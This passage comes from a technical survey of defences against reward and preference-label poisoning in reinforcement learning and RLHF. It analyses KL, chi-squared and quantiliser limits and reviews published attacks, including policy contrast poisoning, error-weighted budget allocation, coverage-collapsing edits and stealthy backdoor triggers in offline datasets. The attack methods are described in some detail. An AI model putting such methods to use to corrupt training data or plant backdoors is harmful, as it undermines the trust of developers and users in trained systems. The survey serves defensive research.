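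The guarantee is little use in the clinic. If the reference prescribes drugs A and B equally often, a 0.5-quantiliser working from the falsified averages always prescribes B. If we measure harm as the shortfall from drug A's recovery rate, the reference's average harm is 0.05. The cap is 2, so the bound is 0.10, which is exactly what patients lose when they are always given B.

The cap also has to apply to the whole sequence of actions. If each of 20 decisions can become twice as likely, a particular sequence of them can become about a million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to problems with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

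### Looser limits

A chi-squared limit caps the average of the ratio π/π₀ instead of its maximum. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the learned policy's answers, minus 1. Writing h̄ for the reference's average harm, the extra harm is

Σ π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) × (h(y) − h̄) ≤ √( χ² × variance of h under π₀ )

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If the harm is an event with probability p under the reference, its probability under the learned policy is at most p + √(χ² p(1 − p)).

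A KL limit is looser again. To raise an event's probability from p to s, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

Raising a behaviour's probability from 1% to 50% requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 1.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Raising it from one in a million to 50% requires about 6.2 nats, which is less than four times as much, even though the behaviour starts out ten thousand times rarer.

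A support constraint alone gives no bound at all, since any answer the reference can give may reach probability one.

The table compares these limits at matching strengths. Any policy that meets the cap of 10 has a χ² of at most 9, and any policy with a χ² of at most 9 has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats.

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour | Highest probability of a 1% behaviour |
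|---|---|---|
| No answer more than 10 times likelier | 0.001% | 10% |
| χ² at most 9 | 0.3% | 31% |
| KL at most 2.3 nats | 20% | 64% |
| Support only | 100% | 100% |

All three numerical limits protect better against behaviour the reference policy almost never shows than against behaviour it sometimes shows. The KL limit still allows the rare behaviour uncomfortably often, but to reach that rate an attacker has to get past the training method as well as the limit.

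### What a KL penalty does to a falsified reward

Language-model training usually uses a KL penalty with weight β instead of a cap, so the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. A false reward is then false evidence, which a strong enough prior can outweigh.

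Suppose every answer has the same reward until someone inflates a bad answer's reward by 5β. Its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. An answer with a reference probability of 1% goes to about 60%, but an answer with a probability of one in a million goes only to about 0.015%. (How many false preference labels it takes to produce such an error is the subject of a later section.)

The rare answer needs its reward inflated by 13.8β to reach a probability of 50%, and the 1% answer needs 4.6β. An attacker who can write any number into the reward field can therefore overcome the penalty for any answer that the reference policy gives a nonzero probability. If the trainer limits rewards to between 0 and R, no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the argument for a capped ratio applies. With R = 1, that cap is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000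 at β = 0.1.

All of this assumes that the attacker cannot change the reference policy. An attacker who can also add records to the reference policy's training data may raise an answer's probability under that policy from one in a million to 1%, and the same false reward then has a larger effect.

### Few corrupt states among many good ones

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed reward may differ from its true reward in any way that depends on the state. It proves that, without further assumptions, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can have a loss close to the largest possible, even when few states are corrupt and good states are common.

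A quantiliser does better. Their version explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If at most k of n states are corrupt, its long-run average loss is at most

1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

on a reward scale from 0 to 1. That is about 0.06 with 0.1% of states corrupt and 0.26 with 2%. The result assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that high true rewards are plentiful. With one of two options corrupt, as in the clinic, the bound is 0.91.

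Random choice helps only if the agent randomises over the right set of options. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. A softmax policy, which gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that samples states spends half its time in each state. Softmax amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy over actions, and that reference policy already enters the corrupt state on most moves.

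They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Ordinary Q-learning earned an average true reward of at most 0.03. With four good tiles, each worth 0.9, a quantiliser earned 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, the same quantiliser earned 0.05.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when a quantiliser has the best guarantee. Suppose the labels never understate the true reward, and overstate it by k on average over the reference policy's behaviour. Overstatement can then be treated as a harm, which a q-quantiliser increases by at most a factor of 1/q, so its true reward is on average at least its labelled reward minus k/q. If the labels can also understate rewards without limit, only plain imitation of the reference policy keeps a guarantee.

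The assumption that k is small fits honest mistakes better than poisoning. *When to use quantilization* defends it by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but ought not to overlook mistakes that the teacher often makes. Someone who falsifies labels, however, has good reason to inflate the rewards of common mistakes, because a quantiliser can still choose those often.

Carey also trained quantilisers on human play in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In the Hopper task, the labelled reward was forward lean, which a robot can maximise by falling over. Quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three tasks, but only one quantiliser setting, on Hopper, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, including Video Pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions.

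### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what a KL limit achieves when the reward is the true utility plus an error. The answer depends on how often the error is very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand gains at least 1 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the reference. At a threshold of a million, the same gain requires about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average barely changes, because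 the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference.

A KL limit therefore still limits harm in this case, but the learner gains nothing from training. A chi-squared limit would block this route whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats has a χ² of about 1,000.

They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without bound if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Poisoning violates the independence assumption, because whoever falsifies the labels chooses the errors based on which answers are good or bad.

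To see which case applies to real reward models, they tested Starling 7B and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. The rewards looked light-tailed on most tests, though the result for Starling on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling overrates, but found none that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference policy. Using the best example in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and both reward models came from ordinary training, so this is weak evidence about reward models trained on poisoned labels. Bounding the reward rules out this failure entirely, and binary rewards are already bounded.

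### When the labels are right on average

A learner can get a guarantee of true improvement, as well as limited harm, if the labels are informative about the reference's own behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that labelled and true rewards have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the reference visits. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference. They prove that

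true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( labelled gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

The proof splits the labelled reward into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so by Cauchy-Schwarz it contributes at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the labelled gain.

An attacker can break the assumption without altering anything rare. In the clinic example, there are only two drugs, and the falsified averages reverse their order. The correlation between the falsified and true averages is therefore −1, so the theorem does not apply.

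In problems with many steps, χ² here compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. Comparing only their choices in each state can miss large differences. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference each time led to dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a true improvement.

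They tested both kinds of penalty with rewards that were misspecified but not poisoned. The table gives median true rewards (higher is better) in four of their five environments. For the chatbot, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the label.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
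| Traffic control, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Any penalty prevented most of the damage. Penalising visits instead of actions made a large difference in glucose control, while switching from KL to chi-squared helped less. Each figure is for the best penalty strength, which a trainer without the true reward could not identify. (A later section covers a method that applies chi-squared penalties to preference data.)

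### When the reference is only an imitation

The bounds guarantee that a behaviour stays rare if the reference policy makes it rare enough. But the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy and the people can both have a small KL divergence from the imitator while the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite.

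The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with short programs. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until some new event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both fit all data from before the event equally well. If the reward and the event are simple to describe, the second explanation needs only a slightly longer program, so the imitator gives it appreciable weight. After the event, a policy can therefore get nearly the highest possible reward with a small total KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the people behaved. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

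No one can run this idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added almost nothing to the KL divergence.

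A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference policy does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, which suggests that Mixtral overestimates how often people do this. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the original model beat the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. The share of silent replies was no smaller in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low KL divergence per token is little reassurance. The silence exploited a poor reward, and an attacker who controls the labels could reward some other simple pattern instead.

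Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. This imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability this is no more than the demonstrator's own probability, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. They had no practical way to compute this imitator and did not test it.

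### The cost of staying close

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to limiting how strongly an agent optimises, because the limit restricts all of the agent's planning and not just the harmful part. It predicts a significant loss of performance and does not expect the method's benefits to justify that loss.

The clinic supports part of this objection, since a heavier KL penalty weakens the effect of both true and false labels. With β = 0.1, training on true labels raises the cure rate from the reference policy's 65.0% to 67.3%, and training on falsified labels lowers it to 63.5%. With β = 1, the cure rates are 65.2% and 64.9%. The same paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, which can prevent it from learning elaborate schemes to obtain reward. That would not help the clinic, where each decision has one step and the false label is attached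 directly to it.

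## Reward attacks that work inside the data

A conservative learner's choice is easy to predict, which helps an attacker. The learner looks for the policy that scores best on the labels among those the data support. Xu and colleagues assume little about their victim beyond its policy scoring within a small margin δ of that best score. False labels can't add a policy to the supported set, but an attacker can succeed just by changing how the supported policies rank.

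### Changing the order

Suppose the attacker wants the learned policy to have a true value below some level V. Call a supported policy good if its true value is at least V, and bad if it is lower. Xu and colleagues prove that the attack is sure to work if some bad policy π₁ satisfies, for every good policy π₂,

labelled value of π₁ > labelled value of π₂ + δ

They also prove that an attack can be guaranteed to work only if some bad policy at least comes within δ of the best good one. For a learner that optimises exactly, δ is zero and the two conditions are the same.

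In the clinic, if V is 0.65, a good policy prescribes drug A at least half the time. The falsifier sets the averages to 0.54 for drug A and 0.60 for drug B. A good policy then scores at most 0.57, while always prescribing B scores 0.60, so the falsifier succeeds against any learner with δ below 0.03.

To reverse the ranking of two policies, the false labels must change the difference between their scores by more than the true gap plus δ, so a wider gap requires a larger change. The attacker can raise the bad policy's score, lower the good one's, or do both.

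### The policy contrast attack

The policy contrast attack of Xu and colleagues raises the rewards of recorded actions that resemble a bad policy's and lowers the rewards of those that resemble good policies'. To find a bad policy that the data support, the attacker trains a conservative learner on the same records with every reward inverted. Training on the true rewards finds a good policy. The attacker looks for several good policies that differ from each other, because the victim could switch to another if the attack targeted only one. In tests, raising or lowering rewards alone did less damage than doing both.

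The method of raising rewards comes from *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), which describes an attack on online learners. The attack penalises the learner in proportion to the distance between its action and the attacker's target action. An online attacker has an advantage because a misled learner may never collect any experience of good behaviour, whereas the good actions in an offline dataset remain there however their rewards are changed.

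The table gives D4RL scores, each the mean of five training runs. Every attack except full inversion has the same total budget, the amount of change needed to invert 30% of the rewards. The last two columns show attacks adapted from online RL, which build their false rewards around a random policy whether or not the data support it. The attacker's learner always used a different algorithm from the victim's.

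| Dataset and learner | No attack | Full inversion | Policy contrast | Random 30% inverted | Random policy promoted | Random policy inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay, implicit Q-learning | 44.3 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 |
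| Walker2d, medium, conservative Q-learning | 81.8 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay, implicit Q-learning | 80.2 | −0.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, conservative Q-learning | 85.2 | 0.7 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 |

On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the attack cut implicit Q-learning's score from 80.2 to 31.9. Inverting 30% of the rewards at random left the score at 78.7, because random inversion at that rate doesn't change the order of the average rewards. Implicit Q-learning had been the most robust standard method in the random-corruption tests of Yang, Zhong and colleagues, so those tests were a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who chose the labels carefully.

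The attack was much weaker elsewhere. TD3+BC's score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data fell only from 91.0 to 76.2. Over all six rows, the attack lowered the average score from 81.4 to 55.2. Random inversion lowered it to 69.1, and the better of the two random-policy attacks lowered it to 59.9.

Other attacks sometimes did more harm. Promoting a random policy cut HalfCheetah's medium-replay score to 1.7, nearly as low as full inversion did, while policy contrast left it at 37.8. Replay data include the early stages of training, so a random policy may lie within their support, though Xu and colleagues don't test this. On Hopper's medium-replay data, two cruder attacks produced lower average scores than policy contrast, but the runs varied too much to rank the three with confidence. Since nobody knows the best attack for a given budget, a learner's score under any of these attacks is only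 an upper limit on its score against a skilled attacker.

Xu and colleagues also ran four learners on one poisoned Hopper dataset. The attack harmed all four, but it harmed AWAC much less than the others. AWAC trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to the valuable ones. This weighted imitation isn't a reliable defence, because implicit Q-learning also uses it and lost 48 points on Walker2d.

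Screening for extreme rewards may not help much either. When the researchers halved the cap on the change to any single reward and kept the total budget the same, the attack became slightly more effective because it spread over more records.

### What full inversion shows about the dataset

Inverting every reward takes more than three times the attack budget of the other attacks, but it approximates the most harm that poisoned labels can do to a learner that stays within the data's support. Without an attack, the two Walker2d datasets gave similar scores, 81.8 and 80.2. Under full inversion, the medium data still gave 67.7, while the medium-replay data gave −0.2. Nearly all the behaviour in the medium data is decent walking, so even the worst supported policy walks, whereas the medium-replay data also contain plenty of stumbling.

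The learner changed along with the dataset, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the dataset's effect. Li and colleagues ran one algorithm on both datasets with negated rewards and got 72.7 and 42.3, a difference of 30.4 points. The dataset therefore matters a great deal, but it probably doesn't account for the whole 68-point gap.

On both Walker2d datasets, policy contrast, the less demanding attack, did about 60% as much damage as full inversion. That amounted to 9 points on the medium data and 48 on the replay data. An attacker with the same relative success does far less damage when the data contain little bad behaviour to choose from.

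The assumption that a learner stays within the support of the data describes some conservative algorithms better than others. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data with fully inverted rewards, TD3+BC scored 13.1, although the worse half of the records averages about 41 and the more strictly pessimistic methods in Li and colleagues' tests stayed near that figure. TD3+BC penalizes straying from recorded actions but does not rule it out, and strongly misleading rewards can apparently outweigh the penalty.

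### The first attacks on fixed datasets

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces research on changing the rewards in a stored dataset back to at least 2008. It describes this problem as easier than attacking an online learner because the attacker has all the data at once. The standard reference is *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The learner attacked in that paper averages the recorded rewards and transitions for each state-action pair, treats the averages as the truth and computes the best policy without any pessimism.

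Against this learner, an attacker who changes only rewards can induce any policy at all, provided that every state-action pair occurs at least once in the data. The proof is short. Choose the Q-values you want the learner to arrive at, for instance m for the target action in every state and 0 for every other action, where m is any positive margin. Every state is then worth m, so the rewards that produce these Q-values are

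- (1 − γ)m for each target action
- −γm for every other action

The next state makes no difference, because all states are worth the same.

A small example has two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, so the learner stays. If the attacker swaps the reward labels, moving gives 1 each time, and always moving is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Staying once and then always moving is worth only 9, so the learner always moves.

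Ma and colleagues also bound the cheapest attack. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the target action's Q-value falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. With T records in all and at least n for each state-action pair, the total change in rewards lies between

½(1 − γ)Δn and ½(1 + γ)ΔT

In the clinic γ is 0, Δ is just over 0.10, n is 500 and T is 1,000, so the bounds are about 25 and 50. The falsifier needed 51 changes of one point each, close to the upper bound. Both bounds grow in proportion to the amount of data, so an attacker must make more changes in a larger dataset, but not to a larger share of the records.

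An attacker's changes to the rewards can be small compared with the original rewards. In one experiment, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 records how to drive to a certain point. Ma and colleagues redirected it to another point with changes whose overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) was 0.73, against 112.94 for the original rewards. Because this learner used a linear control rule, the target policy had to be one that some quadratic cost would produce.

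The assumption that every state-action pair occurs in the data amounts to full support. Without it, a conservative learner would not adopt target policies that involve unseen actions. For actions that do occur, a count-based penalty means an attack needs larger reward changes, but it doesn't prevent the attack unless the rewards have a limited range. The attacker can also count the records, and then has to overcome the difference in penalties as well as the difference in average rewards. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accounts for such learners by using confidence sets for the rewards, without knowing the learners' exact algorithm.

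Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the victim learns. *COPA* (2022) still described poisoning an offline dataset without that knowledge as an open problem. Xu and colleagues get around this problem with the assumption about pessimism, which lets them predict roughly what very different algorithms will do.

### Spending the budget on influential records

Some records affect the learned values much more than others. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure a record's influence by its temporal-difference error, the gap between the current value estimate and the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Let eᵢ be the size of that error for record i, and xᵢ the size of the change the attacker makes to the record. They maximise

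e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

subject to a cap on the sum of the squares of the changes. The solution makes xᵢ proportional to eᵢ, so a record with twice the error gets twice the change. The derivation ignores how records interact in training, and is best read as a rule of thumb.

Their attack can alter more of a record than its reward. On Walker2d, the strongest of seven settings gave the following raw returns:

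| Learner | Clean data | Random noise | Directed changes, random records | Directed changes, high-error records | Changes proportional to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

For conservative Q-learning, the choice of records mattered more than how the attack divided its budget among them. In one of the other settings, equal changes to high-error records did slightly more harm than proportional ones. Implicit Q-learning started from a much lower return but lost only a third of it, while conservative Q-learning lost four fifths.

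Qiu and colleagues claim that the attack evades statistical detection, but they report no detection experiments. They also did not try Robust IQL, whose Huber loss limits the influence of records with large errors and so might weaken this attack in particular.

### Targets that no labels can induce

If a learner keeps a separate average for each action, an attacker can move each average independently. Learners that generalise give the attacker less freedom. Suppose a learner assumes that a drug's benefit is a straight-line function of the dose, and the attacker wants it to prescribe the medium dose. The estimated benefit of the medium dose is always halfway between the estimates for the low and high doses. If false labels push the high dose's estimate below the medium dose's, the low dose's estimate must be above it. The attacker can therefore make the medium dose tie with the other two,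 but can't make it the single best choice.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this observation into a general test for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test looks for a false reward function that makes the target action strictly best in every state the target policy visits, while leaving the rewards of the target actions unchanged. It then finds the largest margin by which the target action can outperform the alternatives. Finding this margin is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

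The attack takes place online against no-regret learners, whose average loss per episode goes to zero as they practise. If the largest margin is positive, the attacker can penalise every departure from the target policy and leave rewards unchanged when the learner complies. The learner departs less and less often, so the average change to rewards per episode also goes to zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that if the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learner can't be steered with so little tampering. They call such problems intrinsically robust.

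They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a network to describe each task with approximately linear features. The attack goals included making HalfCheetah run backwards. Attacks reached their goal in 97% to 100% of cases when the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% when it predicted failure, depending on the task. The same task could be vulnerable with one set of learned features and robust with another, so a "robust" result applies to the features and not necessarily to the task.

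An offline attacker corrupts a finite dataset once, so it doesn't matter whether the corruption required would eventually taper off. Pessimism can also make an attack succeed on a target that the online test rules out, such as the medium dose. Suppose that half the records concern the low dose and half the high dose, and false labels make the two look equally good. The estimate for the medium dose is the average of two independent estimates, so its usual penalty for uncertainty is 29% smaller than the penalty for either of the other doses. A pessimistic learner would therefore break the tie in favour of the medium dose.

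### Attacks on coverage

An attacker who can edit states and actions as well as rewards can also mislead the learner about which behaviour the data support.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on rare behaviour rather than on rewards. The attack groups the records into short patterns of successive decisions, finds the least common patterns and slightly changes their states and actions until they look like common ones. In a dataset made up mostly of driving straight, for instance, it might erase the few examples of turning.

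An attack that edited 1% of the data, keeping each change to about 5% of the original values, cut the return of conservative Q-learning on Walker2d from 3,132 to 438. Behaviour cloning, which uses neither rewards nor value estimates, fell from 744 to 107 on Walker2d and from 3,450 to 384 on Hopper. No defence based on reward labels could have prevented this, because the attack left every reward as the environment had produced it. An anomaly detector did no better on the poisoned records than on clean ones.

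Drops this large are surprising, especially for behaviour cloning, which still had 99% of its examples intact. Zhou and colleagues explain them only in part. They argue that missing sequences enlarge the error because a shortfall in coverage can multiply at each step. With a concentrability coefficient of 2, a five-step sequence could have a coefficient of up to 2⁵ = 32. But this is an upper bound on the error, and deleting the rare sequences did less damage than altering them, so the false records must do some harm beyond the loss of the true ones.

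The researchers suggest generating extra data for thinly covered regions, filtering out implausible sequences and penalising uncertainty over whole sequences, but they haven't tested any of these defences. A stronger penalty for uncertainty could even help the attacker if it made the learner avoid good behaviour that had become scarce in the data.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a policy behave badly when a trigger is present, such as a small mark in a camera image, and normally otherwise. The attacker plants false records in which a harmful action earns a high reward when the trigger appears. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) were the first to do this to offline RL datasets, in *BAFFLE*. They replaced 10% of the records in three robot tasks and a driving task, and trained nine algorithms on the poisoned data.

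Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4% on average, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the attack. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, average performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. All nine algorithms were affected, including behaviour cloning, which copied the harmful actions without using the false rewards. Its return on Hopper fell from 3,544 to 805 when the trigger appeared every ten steps.

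Conservatism offers little protection against planted records that contain a trigger, because those records supply the data coverage that conservatism relies on. Honest data contain few or no examples of the trigger, so when it appears, a learner that stays close to its data is following records that came almost entirely from the attacker.

A backdoor may still fail if the learner generalises from similar situations without the trigger, where the harmful action may look unsupported. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed a backdoor to avoid this. They choose harmful actions close to recorded ones, and a trigger that combines individually normal sensor readings in an unusual way. Like Qiu and colleagues, they concentrate on records with large temporal-difference errors.

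With 5% of the records poisoned, conservative Q-learning on Walker2d had a return of 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps. Gong and colleagues' method poisoned twice as many records but reduced the return only to 1,336. The newer attack needs frequent triggers, though, and the return was still 3,166 when they appeared every 20 steps. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, even a trigger every ten steps reduced the return only from 4,726 to 2,873. Poisoning more records also made the attack easier to notice, because performance dropped even without the trigger. At 10%, Hopper's return without any trigger fell from 1,941 to 937.

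Removing a backdoor after training is hard. Gong and colleagues continued training their poisoned agents on clean data, and performance under the trigger improved by at most 8.1% on any task. A plausible reason is that clean records don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the agent responds to it. Two common methods for finding poisoned records also did badly. Their average F1 scores, which reflect both missed detections and false alarms, were between 0.07 and 0.34, where 1 is the best possible score.

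The attacker still has to make the trigger appear once the agent is in use, and someone who can only edit a database may be unable to do that. If the attacker can, the guarantees for robust algorithms do not directly protect the agent. These guarantees bound the loss in the environment that the honest records describe, and adding triggers to what the agent observes changes that environment.

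## Guarantees for learning from corrupted comparisons

Language models mostly learn from comparisons instead of numeric rewards. An attacker can't enter an extreme reward such as −50 in a preference label, so one false label does only limited harm. But a correct label also carries less information than a correct numeric reward, which weakens the guarantees in a different way.

### What a comparison reveals

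The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so if every answer to a prompt were worth 10 more, people would choose between them as before. A learner therefore can't compute a lower bound on the reward of a single answer the way the pessimist in the bandit did. In Zhou, Wu and Orabona's method, the learner estimates how much better a policy is than a reference policy, and uses the lowest difference consistent with the data.

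Comparisons also provide little information about the size of a strong preference. Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and the trainer estimates the reward gap from the share who prefer the first. An adversary then switches 2% of all the labels to the second answer.

| True reward gap | Share preferring the first answer | Share after the attack | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | −0.08 |
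| 1 | 73.1% | 71.1% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 93.3% | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 3.60 |

The same number of false labels moves the estimate by 0.08 when the answers are equally good and by 1.40 when the gap between them is 5. An attack that widens the estimated gap can move it even further. At a gap of 5, only 0.7% of the labels favour the second answer, so the adversary could switch them all, and the estimated gap would then have no upper limit.

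The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Its slope is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5. The error bounds contain a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope over the allowed gaps. This factor is about 22 if gaps can reach 3 and 150 if they can reach 5. Zhou, Wu and Orabona say that nearly all guarantees for preference learning have such a factor.

### Random flips at a known rate

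Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume random label noise with a flip rate p that the trainer knows. Let L be the DPO loss on a comparison as recorded, and L′ the loss with its label reversed. They train on

((1 − p)L − pL′) / (1 − 2p)

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true label, so the flips add noise but no bias. At a flip rate of p, the trainer needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as with clean labels. That is 1.09 times as many at 2%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

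Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies and data that cover every feature direction, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. If the sample misses some directions, their bound has an extra term that shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). Zhou, Wu and Orabona later removed this term for the same training method. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound also has a factor of order e^β/β, which grows without limit as β approaches zero or infinity, so the bound can't show that a more conservative learner is safer.

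The correction works only if the flips are random. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 labels, random flips at a rate of 2% lower the share of labels favoring the cautious answer A from 73.0% to about 72.1%, and the correction restores it. If an adversary instead switches 200 labels from the bold answer B to A, the share rises to 75.0%, and the correction moves it to 76.0%, further from the true 73.0%.

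### One error bound for RLHF and DPO

We write ε for the contamination level, whatever letter each paper uses. Zhou, Wu and Orabona analyse an adversary who reads the data and then chooses which labels to change. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features for RLHF, and that the policy is log-linear for DPO. In both cases the labels follow a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, so the same error bound applies to both methods.

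They cap the length of each feature difference at 1, so false labels making up a fraction ε of the data shift the average gradient by at most ε. Suppose the data give every feature direction a weight of at least ξ. The curvature of the loss is then at least about γξ in every direction, and the fitted weights move by at most order

ε / (γξ)

With partial coverage, the error is weighted so that rarely covered directions count less. If all the false labels concern one direction with a share w of the data, the error in that direction is about ε/(γw). Weighting it by √w gives ε/(γ√w). The worst case is w = ε, where the adversary controls every label for that direction and the weighted error is √ε/γ.

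In RLHF the learner can now apply pessimism by forming a confidence set of plausible rewards around the fitted one and picking the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference policy is largest. The loss due to corruption is of order √(dκε)/γ, where κ is the relative condition number of the comparator alone. DPO has no separate estimate of uncertainty, so its bound depends on the largest condition number of any policy in the class. The paper cites a proof by Song and colleagues that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence.

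The RLHF trainer has to know ε to choose the size of the confidence set, while the DPO trainer doesn't. This is consistent with the theorem that no learner can adapt to an unknown attack, because the theorem applies only when the data lack full coverage.

Random label flips that a trainer adds for privacy can make poisoning worse. The correction for these flips divides by 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate. At a rate of 25%, every label therefore counts double, including any that an adversary falsified after the flips. If the adversary acts before the flips, the corruption term in the bound doesn't grow.

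Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested this with GPT2-large, a small language model, on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. In one setting they flipped 38% of the labels for privacy and made a random tenth of the labels wrong. The trained model beat its starting point in 64% of tests when the corruption came before the privacy flips, and in 59% when it came after. By calculation, about 40% of the labels end up wrong in the first case and 44% in the second, which may explain the whole difference.

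### When the behaviour being compared may be false too

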